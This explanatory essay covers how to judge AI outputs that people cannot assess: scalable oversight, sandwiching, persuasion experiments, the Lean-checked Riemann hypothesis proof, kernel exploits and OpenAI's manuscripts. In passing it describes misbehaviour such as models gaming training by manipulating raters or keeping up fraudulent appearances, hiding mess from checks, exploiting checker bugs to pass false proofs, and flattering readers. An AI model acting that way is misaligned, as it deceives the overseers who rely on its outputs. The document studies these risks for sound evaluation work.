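# Evaluating AI outputs that human judges cannot assess

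## What it means for a judge to be unable to assess an output

The judge is the person or program that decides whether an AI system's output is good. The ground truth is the correct answer or real outcome that would settle the question, even if nobody knows it. Until recently, the judge was usually better at the task than the system. Huyen writes in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* that companies considered a fraud-detection model good if it matched professional fraud analysts. The analysts labelled a set of transactions once, and engineers compared each model's answers with those labels. This method becomes impractical when experts are too slow or too expensive, and it fails when the system does the task better than they do. AI systems now write proofs, forecasts and research code that the people responsible for them often cannot check. An output that looks strange may be a mistake,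 or it may be better than anything the judge could have produced.

Human judgment matters in training as well as in testing. Developers need some signal that separates better outputs from worse ones, and *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. In Go, a program can compute it because the rules determine who won. For most useful tasks, people supply it by demonstrating the task or judging attempts at it. The usual method with language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers adjust the main model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. The paper calls a third group of tasks "beyond human scale". Its examples include economic policy and the security of a large computer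 network, where one person can neither do the task nor understand enough of it to judge someone else's work.

A judge who approves a wrong output commits a false acceptance. This makes a test score less accurate, but it does more damage in training, which rewards approval and so shifts the model towards whatever gets approved. Christiano and colleagues warned that a system trained hard on user satisfaction might keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. A gap in the judge's ability is therefore unlikely to remain a source of random error, because training can steer the model towards the wrong outputs that the judge approves.

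### Four reasons a judge may fail

The simplest reason a judge cannot assess an output is lack of skill. Huyen notes that most people can see when a first grader's arithmetic is wrong, but few can do the same for doctoral-level mathematics. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows how much skill a fair verdict can require. Thirty mathematicians, three per problem, refereed 39 solutions that four AI systems produced for ten unpublished research problems. The referees repeatedly found solutions that treated the routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes by calling a key claim standard or by citing papers that did not contain it. This makes assessment harder for less skilled readers, who can check only the routine parts. One false step is enough to invalidate a proof, even if everything after it follows correctly, and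 *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that the error can be invisible on the surface.

A judge may have the skill to assess an output but lack the context. Anyone who reads English can tell that a gibberish book summary is bad, but Huyen observes that the judge may have to read the book before assessing a coherent one. Training in summarization would not provide that context.

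Judges may also lack the time to assess an output, even when they could understand it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. The engineers there could follow any given piece of that code but cannot read all of it, and one OpenAI researcher quoted in the paper says he barely looks at raw code any more. Bodkin and his co-authors expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI output exceeds what experts can understand. Wrong outputs also take time to read, and the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the organisers of First Proof made that time part of the evaluation in their third batch.

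Finally, the correct answer may be unavailable. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a forecast, which nobody can check until the event. A harder example from the paper is a prediction that a suspect would commit another crime. If the court jails the suspect because of that prediction, nobody can observe what the suspect would have done if released. A model's report about its own internal state raises a similar difficulty, because an observer may have no independent way to check it.

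The right remedy depends on why the judge cannot assess the output. If the judge lacks expertise, a better-qualified judge solves the problem, and if the judge lacks information, documents solve it. If the judge lacks time, more reviewers or a well-chosen sample help. None of these helps when no one can find out the right answer, though waiting sometimes does. Real cases combine these reasons. For example, checking a long proof in a narrow field may require skill that only a few dozen people have and weeks that none of them can spare.

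A judge can have good grounds for trusting a system in general but no way to assess a particular output. For example, people can measure a chess program's strength by counting its wins and still be unable, as Fluri and colleagues stress, to find errors in its individual moves.

### Correct, understood, convincing

An output is correct if it agrees with the ground truth. It is understood if somebody can explain what it claims or does, and why. It is convincing if the judge ends up believing it. Only correctness is independent of the audience, and any of the three can occur without the others. A chess move may be correct even though nobody understands it. A student may be able to explain how a fallacious argument is meant to work, line by line, and believe it.

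In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured how convincing an AI assistant can be when it is wrong. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and got about half of them right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an assistant built on the language model GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always argued against the student's own answer, which was right for about half of the students.

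The assistant persuaded the student 79% of the time. It succeeded slightly more often when arguing for false answers (82%) than for true ones (76%), but the difference is well within chance. A good record made students more likely to accept a false answer. When the assistant had been right four times in a row and then argued for a false answer in the fifth conversation, it succeeded in 96% of 24 trials.

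These rates are probably near the highest that persuasion can produce. For the fifth conversation, the researchers chose a question the student had been least sure about, with an average confidence of 21%, and they estimated that about 40% of students would have switched by chance alone. The students were still no more accurate after that conversation (47%) than before it (51%), so the persuasiveness of an answer gave people in their position no detectable information about whether it was true.

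Bodkin and colleagues propose making understanding a compulsory safeguard. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research work and question the people responsible for it, who would have to explain it without help from an AI. If they could not, any release that depended on the work would stop until they could. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without comprehension is meaningless. That seems right for a laboratory whose staff have promised to supervise what their systems build, but it is too strong as a general rule. People have good reason to rely on a chess engine's evaluation that they cannot explain, because the engine wins. When approval rests on such indirect evidence, its value depends on how good the evidence is.

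### Why error and superior competence look alike

Suppose an expert answers a long series of yes/no questions and is right 90% of the time. An AI system answers the same questions, and its errors are independent of hers. With only two possible answers, they disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong. If *a* is the AI's accuracy and *e* the expert's, then

P(AI right, given that they disagree) = *a*(1 − *e*) / [*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*]

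If an AI is right 95% of the time, the probability that it is right and the judge is wrong is 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095. The probability that the AI is wrong and the judge is right is 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045. The AI is therefore right in 0.095 / 0.140, or about 68%, of their disagreements. The same calculation for weaker systems gives the following results per 1,000 questions.

| AI accuracy | Only the AI is right | Only the expert is right | Disagreements | Share in which the AI is right |
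|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 45 | 140 | 68% |
| 90% | 90 | 90 | 180 | 50% |
| 80% | 80 | 180 | 260 | 31% |

A single disagreement looks the same to the expert in every row, because all she sees is an answer she thinks is wrong. Other things being equal, she should defer to the system if it is 95% accurate and overrule it if it is 80% accurate, but she cannot tell from the answer how accurate the system is.

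A track record on questions with known answers would help the expert tell the two systems apart. On twenty such questions, the stronger system would make about one error and the weaker one about four, so a few dozen questions would begin to separate them. Without known answers, the expert may be tempted to grade the systems against her own. The 95% system would then agree with her on 86% of questions. A perfect system would agree with her on only 90%, because she would mark it wrong wherever she was mistaken, and a system could score 100% only by copying her mistakes.

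People do not seem to learn how accurate a system is just by using it. Across experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who learned the right answers as they went came to follow an always-right assistant 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21%. Participants who never learned the answers followed the always-right assistant 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%.

The calculation simplifies in at least two ways. It assumes that the expert and the AI make errors independently, which is a strong assumption because people and models learn from many of the same books. Say the expert and the 95% system are both wrong on 30 questions in 1,000, where independence would give 5. The AI is then right in 78% of their disagreements, but the share of agreed answers that are wrong rises from about 0.6% to 3.3%. Accuracy also varies with the type of question. A system that is right 95% of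 the time overall may do much worse on the questions where it disagrees with experts, and the overall figure would then overstate its accuracy on those questions. On open-ended questions, both parties can also be wrong in different ways.

### Scalable oversight and the sandwiching design

In alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, the problem was first that careful assessment took too long. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, describes a robot that cleans an office. Its designers would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office closely for a few hours. They can't spend hours on every training example, so they use quicker checks, such as whether the user seems happy or whether any dirt is visible. A robot that hides the mess under the rug does well on both. The paper mainly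 suggests combining a few careful evaluations with many quick ones and letting the system learn when the quick ones can replace the careful ones. It called the problem scalable oversight, a name that is still used.

That approach assumes that a careful evaluation exists but is expensive. Christiano and colleagues dropped the assumption two years later. In their method, iterated amplification, a person breaks a question that is too large to answer into smaller ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the results. The model then trains on the combined answers, improves a little, and helps with the next round. The method uses no outside answer key. It works only if hard questions can be broken into pieces that a weaker judge can handle, which the experiments could not test. They used five small algorithmic puzzles, and a hand-written program did the splitting in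 place of a person. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that this left open whether people could divide up real problems.

By 2022 researchers used the term more broadly. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most skills relevant to the task. No such systems existed yet to experiment on, so they used sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021 and nobody had tried. The experimenter picks a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than specialists. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model using the oversight method under test, without help from the specialists or their writings. The specialists mark the result only after the participants are satisfied and stop.

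The example was whether people with no clinical training could get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting a doctor or a textbook. They would be unable to assess the advice themselves, a position everyone may one day be in with stronger systems. In this case, doctors can assess the results afterwards, so the experimenters can improve the method and try again. The long-run aim is a method that works on the first attempt, without experts to check the results.

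A sandwiching experiment needs questions that somebody can answer, because participants may finish confident and wrong, and without specialists or an existing answer key the experimenter could not tell that from success. In their first trial, Bowman's team used multiple-choice questions with known answers and left the specialists out. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the tasks that require scalable oversight are by definition those on which people struggle to evaluate performance, so it is hard to verify that a method works on them. Because a sandwiching experiment uses questions with known answers, it cannot show that a method's success will carry over to questions without them.

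Researchers still use the design, with the same three roles, for instance in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026). Specialists who cannot solve a problem that spans several fields can often still say that certain options are definitely wrong, and *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) describes how to estimate a system's accuracy from such partial verdicts. The paper checks its estimates, however, on established benchmarks with known answers. According to Bodkin and colleagues, there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory running a scalable oversight protocol in production.

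## A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no one has read in full

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Instead of a paper, he released about 17.4 million lines of computer code in 175,187 files. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expressed "full confidence" that the proof was correct. By then nobody had read the whole proof, which would take about 200 days of nonstop reading at one line a second.

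The zeta function takes a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of those other points have real part ½.

The zeros matter because they determine how far the count of prime numbers can differ from a standard estimate. For the first trillion whole numbers, the estimate is about 37.6 billion primes and is off by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026). The hypothesis limits this error even for numbers far too large to check by counting. Alpöge's code also proves a generalisation to Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function that mathematicians use to study primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. He wrote that he published only code because a written version would have been a "massive unreadable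 travesty of 'slop'".

### How Lean checks a proof

The code is in Lean, a programming language for stating theorems and writing proofs that a computer can check. In this process, called formal verification, a small program confirms that every step follows from stated rules and axioms. In Lean, a mathematical statement is a type, a description that a piece of data may or may not fit, and a proof is a piece of data that fits it. Checking a proof therefore resembles how an ordinary compiler rejects a program that puts text where a number belongs.

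Lean does this in two layers, which Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares to a bookkeeper and an auditor. A large elaborator expands the shortcuts that people and models write into full detail in a minimal language, and a small kernel only checks that detail step by step. A mistake in the elaborator cannot by itself get a false theorem through, because the kernel would reject the result. People have to trust the kernel, which specialists can read and rewrite, but not the author. Checking the steps doesn't require understanding what the proof is about, so a longer proof only takes more computing time.

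Mathematicians first wanted machine checking for proofs written by people. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and reported that they were 99% sure it was correct. In 2003 Hales started a project to have a machine check the proof, and he finished in 2014.

### Valid proofs of the wrong thing

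A successful check shows that the theorem written in the file follows from the axioms. Whether that theorem is the one people care about is a separate matter, and a small example shows how the two can come apart. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It is notoriously hard, yet this proof is valid Lean:

```lean
-- intended: no number strictly between 1 and n divides n
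def IsPrime (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  1 < n ∧ ∀ d, 1 < d → d < n → ¬ (n ∣ d)

theorem all_prime (n : Nat) (h : 1 < n) : IsPrime n := by
  refine ⟨h, fun d h1 h2 h3 => ?_⟩
  have := Nat.le_of_dvd (by omega) h3
  omega

theorem goldbach (n : Nat) (h : 2 < n) (even : n % 2 = 0) :
    ∃ p q, IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime q ∧ p + q = n :=
  ⟨2, n - 2, all_prime _ (by omega), all_prime _ (by omega), by omega⟩
```

The fault is in the third line. In Lean, `d ∣ n` means "*d* divides *n*", but the definition reverses the two letters. No positive number smaller than *n* is a multiple of *n*, so every number above 1 counts as "prime", and the theorem shows only that an even number above 2 equals 2 plus a number greater than 1. Every step is sound, but a reader who looked only at the last theorem would mistake it for Goldbach's conjecture.

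Correcting the definition still leaves another way to cheat, which is to assume the hard part:

```lean
axiom key_step (n : Nat) (h : 2 < n) (even : n % 2 = 0) :
    ∃ p q, IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime q ∧ p + q = n

theorem goldbach (n : Nat) (h : 2 < n) (even : n % 2 = 0) :
    ∃ p q, IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime q ∧ p + q = n :=
  key_step n h even

#print axioms goldbach
-- 'goldbach' depends on axioms: [key_step]
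```

Lean also accepts this, because anyone may declare an axiom. The last command catches it by listing every axiom a theorem depends on, however deep in the files it is declared. The wrong definition is harder to catch, because no command can check whether it matches what the author meant by "prime".

Both faults occur in practice. *MENTA v6* (González, 2025), posted by a newcomer to Lean's discussion forum in May 2025, presented an equivalence with the Riemann hypothesis that Lean had checked with no unfinished steps. Five minutes later another member quoted a line whose comment labelled the zeta function a stub, or stand-in. Engineers at the security company Trail of Bits produced the other fault deliberately in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). They found a text-handling function for which Lean's logical definition gave an empty string while the compiled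 version returned the whole original. From that contradiction they derived Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The proof relied on trusting the compiler, which appeared as an extra entry in the axiom list.

### Checking 17 million lines in a day

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads several Lean projects, published four questions to ask of any proof "checked in Lean". They were whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities worked through all four in a day. Much of the detail comes from Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports his results.

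Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files without an error, and dozens of other people got the same output. This rules out missing files, broken references and code that works only on the author's computer. Compiling is a weak test on its own, since both Goldbach files would pass it.

Lean's kernel checked the proof itself, which rules out any step that does not follow from earlier ones. Such steps are the main risk in a long argument in a conventional paper, and the First Proof referees repeatedly found problems in steps described as standard. The kernel accepts no step, standard or not, without its full derivation.

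Sutherland also listed the proof's axioms and found only the three that mathematics in Lean ordinarily uses. `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, `Classical.choice` picks an element from any non-empty collection, and `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal. The list would have had a fourth entry if Alpöge or Claude had assumed the hypothesis or used Lean's placeholder for an unfinished step.

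The next danger was a wrong definition, as in the Goldbach example. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a one-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge did not write. Members of the community put that statement in a separate file that used none of his code, and two programs, comparator and con-leche, confirmed that his theorem was identical to it. This rules out a redefinition of "zeta" or "zero" somewhere in the 17 million lines. The remaining question is whether Mathlib's own definition is right, which people can assess. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced the definition. The same project proved a classical theorem about primes in sequences, which a badly wrong definition would probably have blocked. Sutherland also tested whether the new result could be used to prove other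 statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

Other checkers then repeated the kernel's work to rule out a bug in the kernel. The program nanoda, written in a different programming language, accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it in a little over three. All the files also passed lean4lean, a version of the checker written in Lean itself, though five passed only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of computing steps. In *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, pengowray reports that the nanoda runs covered 1,484,729 separate declarations, far more than the theorems a person would count, because Lean generates many auxiliary ones.

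Finally, a group at MIT rebuilt everything on an isolated machine, and Xataka reports that the result matched the others byte for byte. Lean files can run programs while they compile, and a malicious file could interfere with the kernel or alter its output. The matching rebuild makes it unlikely that any one computer had produced a doctored file. The checkers also read an export that contained only the proof as data, so no code from Alpöge's files ran during the check.

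### Bugs in the kernel

Four months earlier, a bug had been letting Lean's kernel accept false proofs. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean (2026) release notes of 22 July. A malicious program running alongside the kernel could use the bug to get any theorem accepted, but the recommended procedure, which uses comparator, was safe.

A worse case followed on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, another old problem about whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance. It had no unfinished steps, and Lean accepted it because the file exploited a flaw in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, a way of building data structures out of other structures that contain them. According to an account by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, excerpted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug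 #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file on 28 July to a short proof of a contradiction, from which anything follows, and the developers had a fix ready an hour after his report. Lean (2026) acknowledged in release notes published the same day that the bug worked even against comparator. The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single file could exploit both it and a different, recently fixed bug in nanoda.

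A common defence of the method, given in Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, is that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to turn up in another. That is usually right, but it has failed at least once. The notes for another release of Lean record a bogus proof that both the official kernel and nanoda accepted, though the developers believe lean4lean would have rejected it. Programs that implement the same rules can go wrong in the same difficult places, so three approvals are weaker evidence than they would be if the programs' errors were independent. These places can be predictable. *Lean4Lean* (2024) had pointed out that an existing proof of the soundness of Lean's logic no longer applied directly to the current version, partly because of nested inductive types, the feature that the Collatz file exploited two years later.

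The most valuable checkers for the Riemann proof may therefore be con-leche and a companion called con-ron. Each comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is consistent. The compiler and hardware they rely on could still fail, but they would have to fail in the same direction on many different machines.

Kernel bugs matter more when an AI writes the proof. A person who makes an honest mistake is very unlikely to hit one by accident. But if developers reward a model whenever Lean accepts its file, they reward an exploit as much as a proof, and the July cases show that people working with current models can find exploits. Nobody has reported any sign of an exploit in this proof, and Sutherland put the chance of something strange at roughly zero.

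### What nobody could explain

By the end of 21 November, the proof was correct as far as anyone could tell and had convinced the people best placed to judge, but even Alpöge did not understand it. He had steered the work towards a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved an analogue of the hypothesis in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's argument relies on a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced that technique with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a footnote in which Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in Claude's parts and that his account of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". He referred doubters to the Lean code.

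Outsiders had a rough map of the argument within days. nasqret (2026), in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, divides it into three stages:

- The chains of theta lifts, with much other machinery, give an upper bound on certain sums over primes. The bound holds throughout stretches of the number line that start as far out as one likes.
- A zero of the zeta function to the right of the line with real part ½ would leave a trace in those sums that the bound forbids, so there is none.
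- The zeta function has a mirror symmetry about that line, so there is no zero to the left either, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

The second and third stages are familiar. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first, and the map contains no explanation of why that stage works.

Some mathematicians were angry. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, in The Algorithmic Bridge, collects several reactions. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called the release "garbled", and Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to publish a proof one did not fully understand. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about asking "why?" and that the proof does not answer that question at all. These objections concern what an author owes to readers, not whether the proof is correct, and on that point Alpöge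 would have failed the comprehension audit that Bodkin and colleagues propose, at least for Claude's parts.

How much it matters that people don't understand the proof depends on what they want the result for. Many theorems in number theory assume only that the Riemann hypothesis is true, so the proof made them unconditional at once. Extending the method to new problems requires understanding it. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London told WIRED's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* that knowing a proof exists is different from understanding it, and that understanding it could open new areas of mathematics.

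Lean had previously certified arguments that its users only partly followed. The Fields medallist Peter Scholze had "small lingering doubts" about one of his own theorems, and according to slides from Lean (2026), a team under Johan Commelin verified and even simplified the proof without fully understanding it. But Scholze had written that proof and could explain most of it. Anthropic's earlier Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, at 13 million lines, followed a proof by Andrew Wiles that specialists had studied for decades, and Buzzard remarked in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learned nothing about mathematics from it. When Lean certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, there was no human proof to fall back on.

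### From 17.4 million lines to 76,000

The length of the code was a poor guide to the length of the argument. Alpöge had predicted this in the note, which thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*: "My intuition insists it will be massively simplified". Volunteers were the first to try shortening the code, by deleting whatever the final theorems did not use. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that this removed at most about 8%, and that the trimmed version never compiled. The volunteers did learn that the concluding argument needed only 6.6% of the code, while the rest built tools, many of them new to Lean.

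On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released two rewritten editions of the proof with colleagues and Claude. One aims at readability and has 300,000 lines, and the other aims at brevity and has 76,000. Some reports gave the first figure as the length of the shortened proof, and others gave the second.

| Edition | Files | Lines of code | All lines, with comments and blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
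| Original, 20 November | 175,187 | about 15 million | 17.4 million |
| Readable, 25 November | 801 | about 300,000 | 477,000 |
| Compact, 25 November | 792 | about 76,000 | 113,000 |

The figure of 15 million lines for the original is Sernau's own and probably excludes comments and blank lines. The widely repeated reduction of 99.6% compares all the lines of the original with only the code in the compact edition. Counting every line in both gives 99.3%. Sernau said he expanded the definitions into one long flat proof, looked for simplifications across the old file boundaries, and then repacked it. A few parts needed new arguments. The compact edition builds in an hour or two on a modest computer, while the original takes 21 hours on a powerful rented one.

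The rewrite is also evidence that the proof is correct. The false Collatz disproof shrank to a few lines once someone looked for what made it work, because an exploit needs only one contradiction. After a far more aggressive search for shortcuts, the Riemann proof was still 76,000 lines of number theory with the same three axioms, as one would expect of a real proof. The checkers also accepted the new editions, and on 26 November Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo announced that he had finished checking the compact one, as Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* reports.

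A version that people can read is taking longer to produce. Alpöge had mentioned a written draft of more than 250,000 pages, which many outlets repeated, but on 23 November he said that the number was a joke and apologised. ITHome's estimate that the compact edition would correspond to under 1,300 pages is scaled down from that number, so it is unfounded. Rubinstein, with help from several AI models, had a 265-page account by 22 November, in which some intermediate results still lacked readable proofs. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, he has since set out the core argument in 15 steps, while a project called rh-lean-roadmap has produced an exposition of 1,687 pages and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki one of 1,155. AI systems wrote much of both expositions, and no independent mathematician had finished reviewing either by the end of November. No automatic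 check flags a wrong sentence in a readable exposition, so the difficulty that Lean had removed returns.

According to the same article, the company Axiom Math announced an extension to a wider family of zeta functions on 29 November. An independent check the next day found that the code compiles and depends on exactly three outside axioms, all of which the company had declared. Each axiom stands for a published theorem that nobody has yet formalized in Lean. The extension therefore depends on whether the axioms match the theorems they cite, which specialists have to judge by reading.

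No one has documented a serious error in the original proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution. Its rules require publication in a recognised outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, noted in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

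### Where else such a check is possible

A judge can use this method when there is an exact statement of what counts as success, short enough for people to vet, and a proof that a program can check. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that engineers verify chip designs this way and that French researchers have used it to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. De Moura recalls in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that proving a program free of bugs used to cost ten times as much as writing it, so only critical areas such as cryptography justified the expense. Models that can write millions of lines of Lean in two weeks may make such proofs affordable in other areas.

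Making proofs easier to produce does not narrow the specification gap, the difference between what a checker tested and what people wanted to know. For the Riemann hypothesis the gap was tiny, because mathematicians had agreed on the exact statement long before anyone had a proof. For software that calculates family benefits, somebody has to translate the law into formal rules. If the translation is wrong, the software will pay the wrong amount even though it has been proved to follow those rules.

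In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to another of the Clay Institute's prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The proof checks in Lean, and community members confirmed it with checkers they had built themselves, but mathematicians still argue about whether it answers the original question. More checkers would not settle this, because they would all check the same formal statement. Someone has to compare that statement with the problem as the institute posed it.

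Most of what people ask of AI systems has no formal statement. Nobody can write down in Lean what makes a summary fair or a research question worth a year's work. Software tests specify a program's behaviour only for the cases that whoever wrote them thought of, and the tests may be faulty. A forecast can have an exact condition for success and still be impossible to prove before the event. Even a mathematical result can be formally checked only if someone has formalised it, and not everything in the hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October had been formalised.

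## OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased internal model. They form 372 families of related results. A family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The claimed results include proofs of a weaker form of the still unproved Riemann hypothesis and of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Most results came from one AI agent answering a single prompt, as Dent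 (2026) notes in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean. For the others, readers had only the text, and OpenAI warned that some of these might contain errors, as Infobae (2026) reports. Published counts of the Lean proofs differ. Information Age (2026) reported 300 formalised results a few days after the release, which is about 42% of the manuscripts. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted 127 solved problems with Lean code, or 34% of 372. The counts may differ because the first is of manuscripts and the second is of problems.

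### One sign error, three withdrawals

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to correcting an obsolete citation. Zvi (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the withdrawn papers came from a cluster without Lean proofs.

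Reports differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. If OpenAI found the error within a day of publishing the manuscripts, it could probably have found it beforehand.

OpenAI keeps the earlier versions public when it corrects a manuscript, so outsiders can see what changed. On 29 November, Infobae still reported three withdrawals and a formalisation rate of 42%, though it may have been repeating October's figures.

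### What experts made of the texts

Kevin Buzzard, the Lean specialist, went through 30 manuscripts close to his work in number theory. According to Infobae, which cites his interview with New Scientist, he found only seven relevant and only one formally verified, and he expected the results to take time to gain acceptance. Many of the papers are more than 100 pages long. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the abstracts, which fill about 40 pages.

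Specialists could not follow some of the manuscripts. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and told her it would have gone "straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was kinder about the papers he looked at, which he thought did better at citing other people's work.

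Until recently, deleting such an email was reasonable. Mathematicians can't read every claimed solution to a famous problem that strangers send them, and the writing was a quick way to decide which ones deserved a closer look, because people who could write a clear, conventional paper had usually spent years learning the subject. Referees could also rely on the author's sincerity. The essay *Accelerating mathematics* describes refereeing a human's paper on the assumption that the author believes the proof, and how depressing it is to read a language model's proof while wondering whether the system is just trying to please.

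The quality of a proof's writing is now a poor guide to whether the proof is correct. Some of the First Proof solutions looked meticulous but glossed over the hard steps, while Alpöge's unreadable proof passed every check. A lab can also have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper with a friendly introduction, as an advisory group of mathematicians recommended a week before the release. This is good advice, because people can only check what they can follow. But wrong proofs will get the same treatment as right ones, so the polish won't be evidence that the author was competent.

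Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, about the results, and it described at least one high-profile claim as "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite without a complete expert audit. An audit is sensible for any unverified proof, but the model's dismissal is weak evidence that the claim is wrong. An older model may reject a correct proof because it cannot follow it, and the passage Lee quotes identifies no faulty step for a mathematician to check. Approval would also have been weak evidence, since models from one company may share the same errors.

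### Auditing a random sample

No group of experts could referee 722 manuscripts quickly, but they could referee a random sample and use it to limit how many of the rest are likely to be wrong. Suppose a fraction *p* of the manuscripts contain a serious error, and auditors pick *n* of them at random. The probability that they pick no faulty manuscript is about

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If the error rate were 4.9%, a sample of 60 papers would contain no errors with probability 0.951^60, or about 5%. At any higher error rate, the probability would be lower. Auditors who found no error in 60 papers could therefore give 4.9% as a 95% upper bound on the error rate. A quick approximation of this bound is 3/*n*, where *n* is the sample size, which gives 5% for 60 papers.

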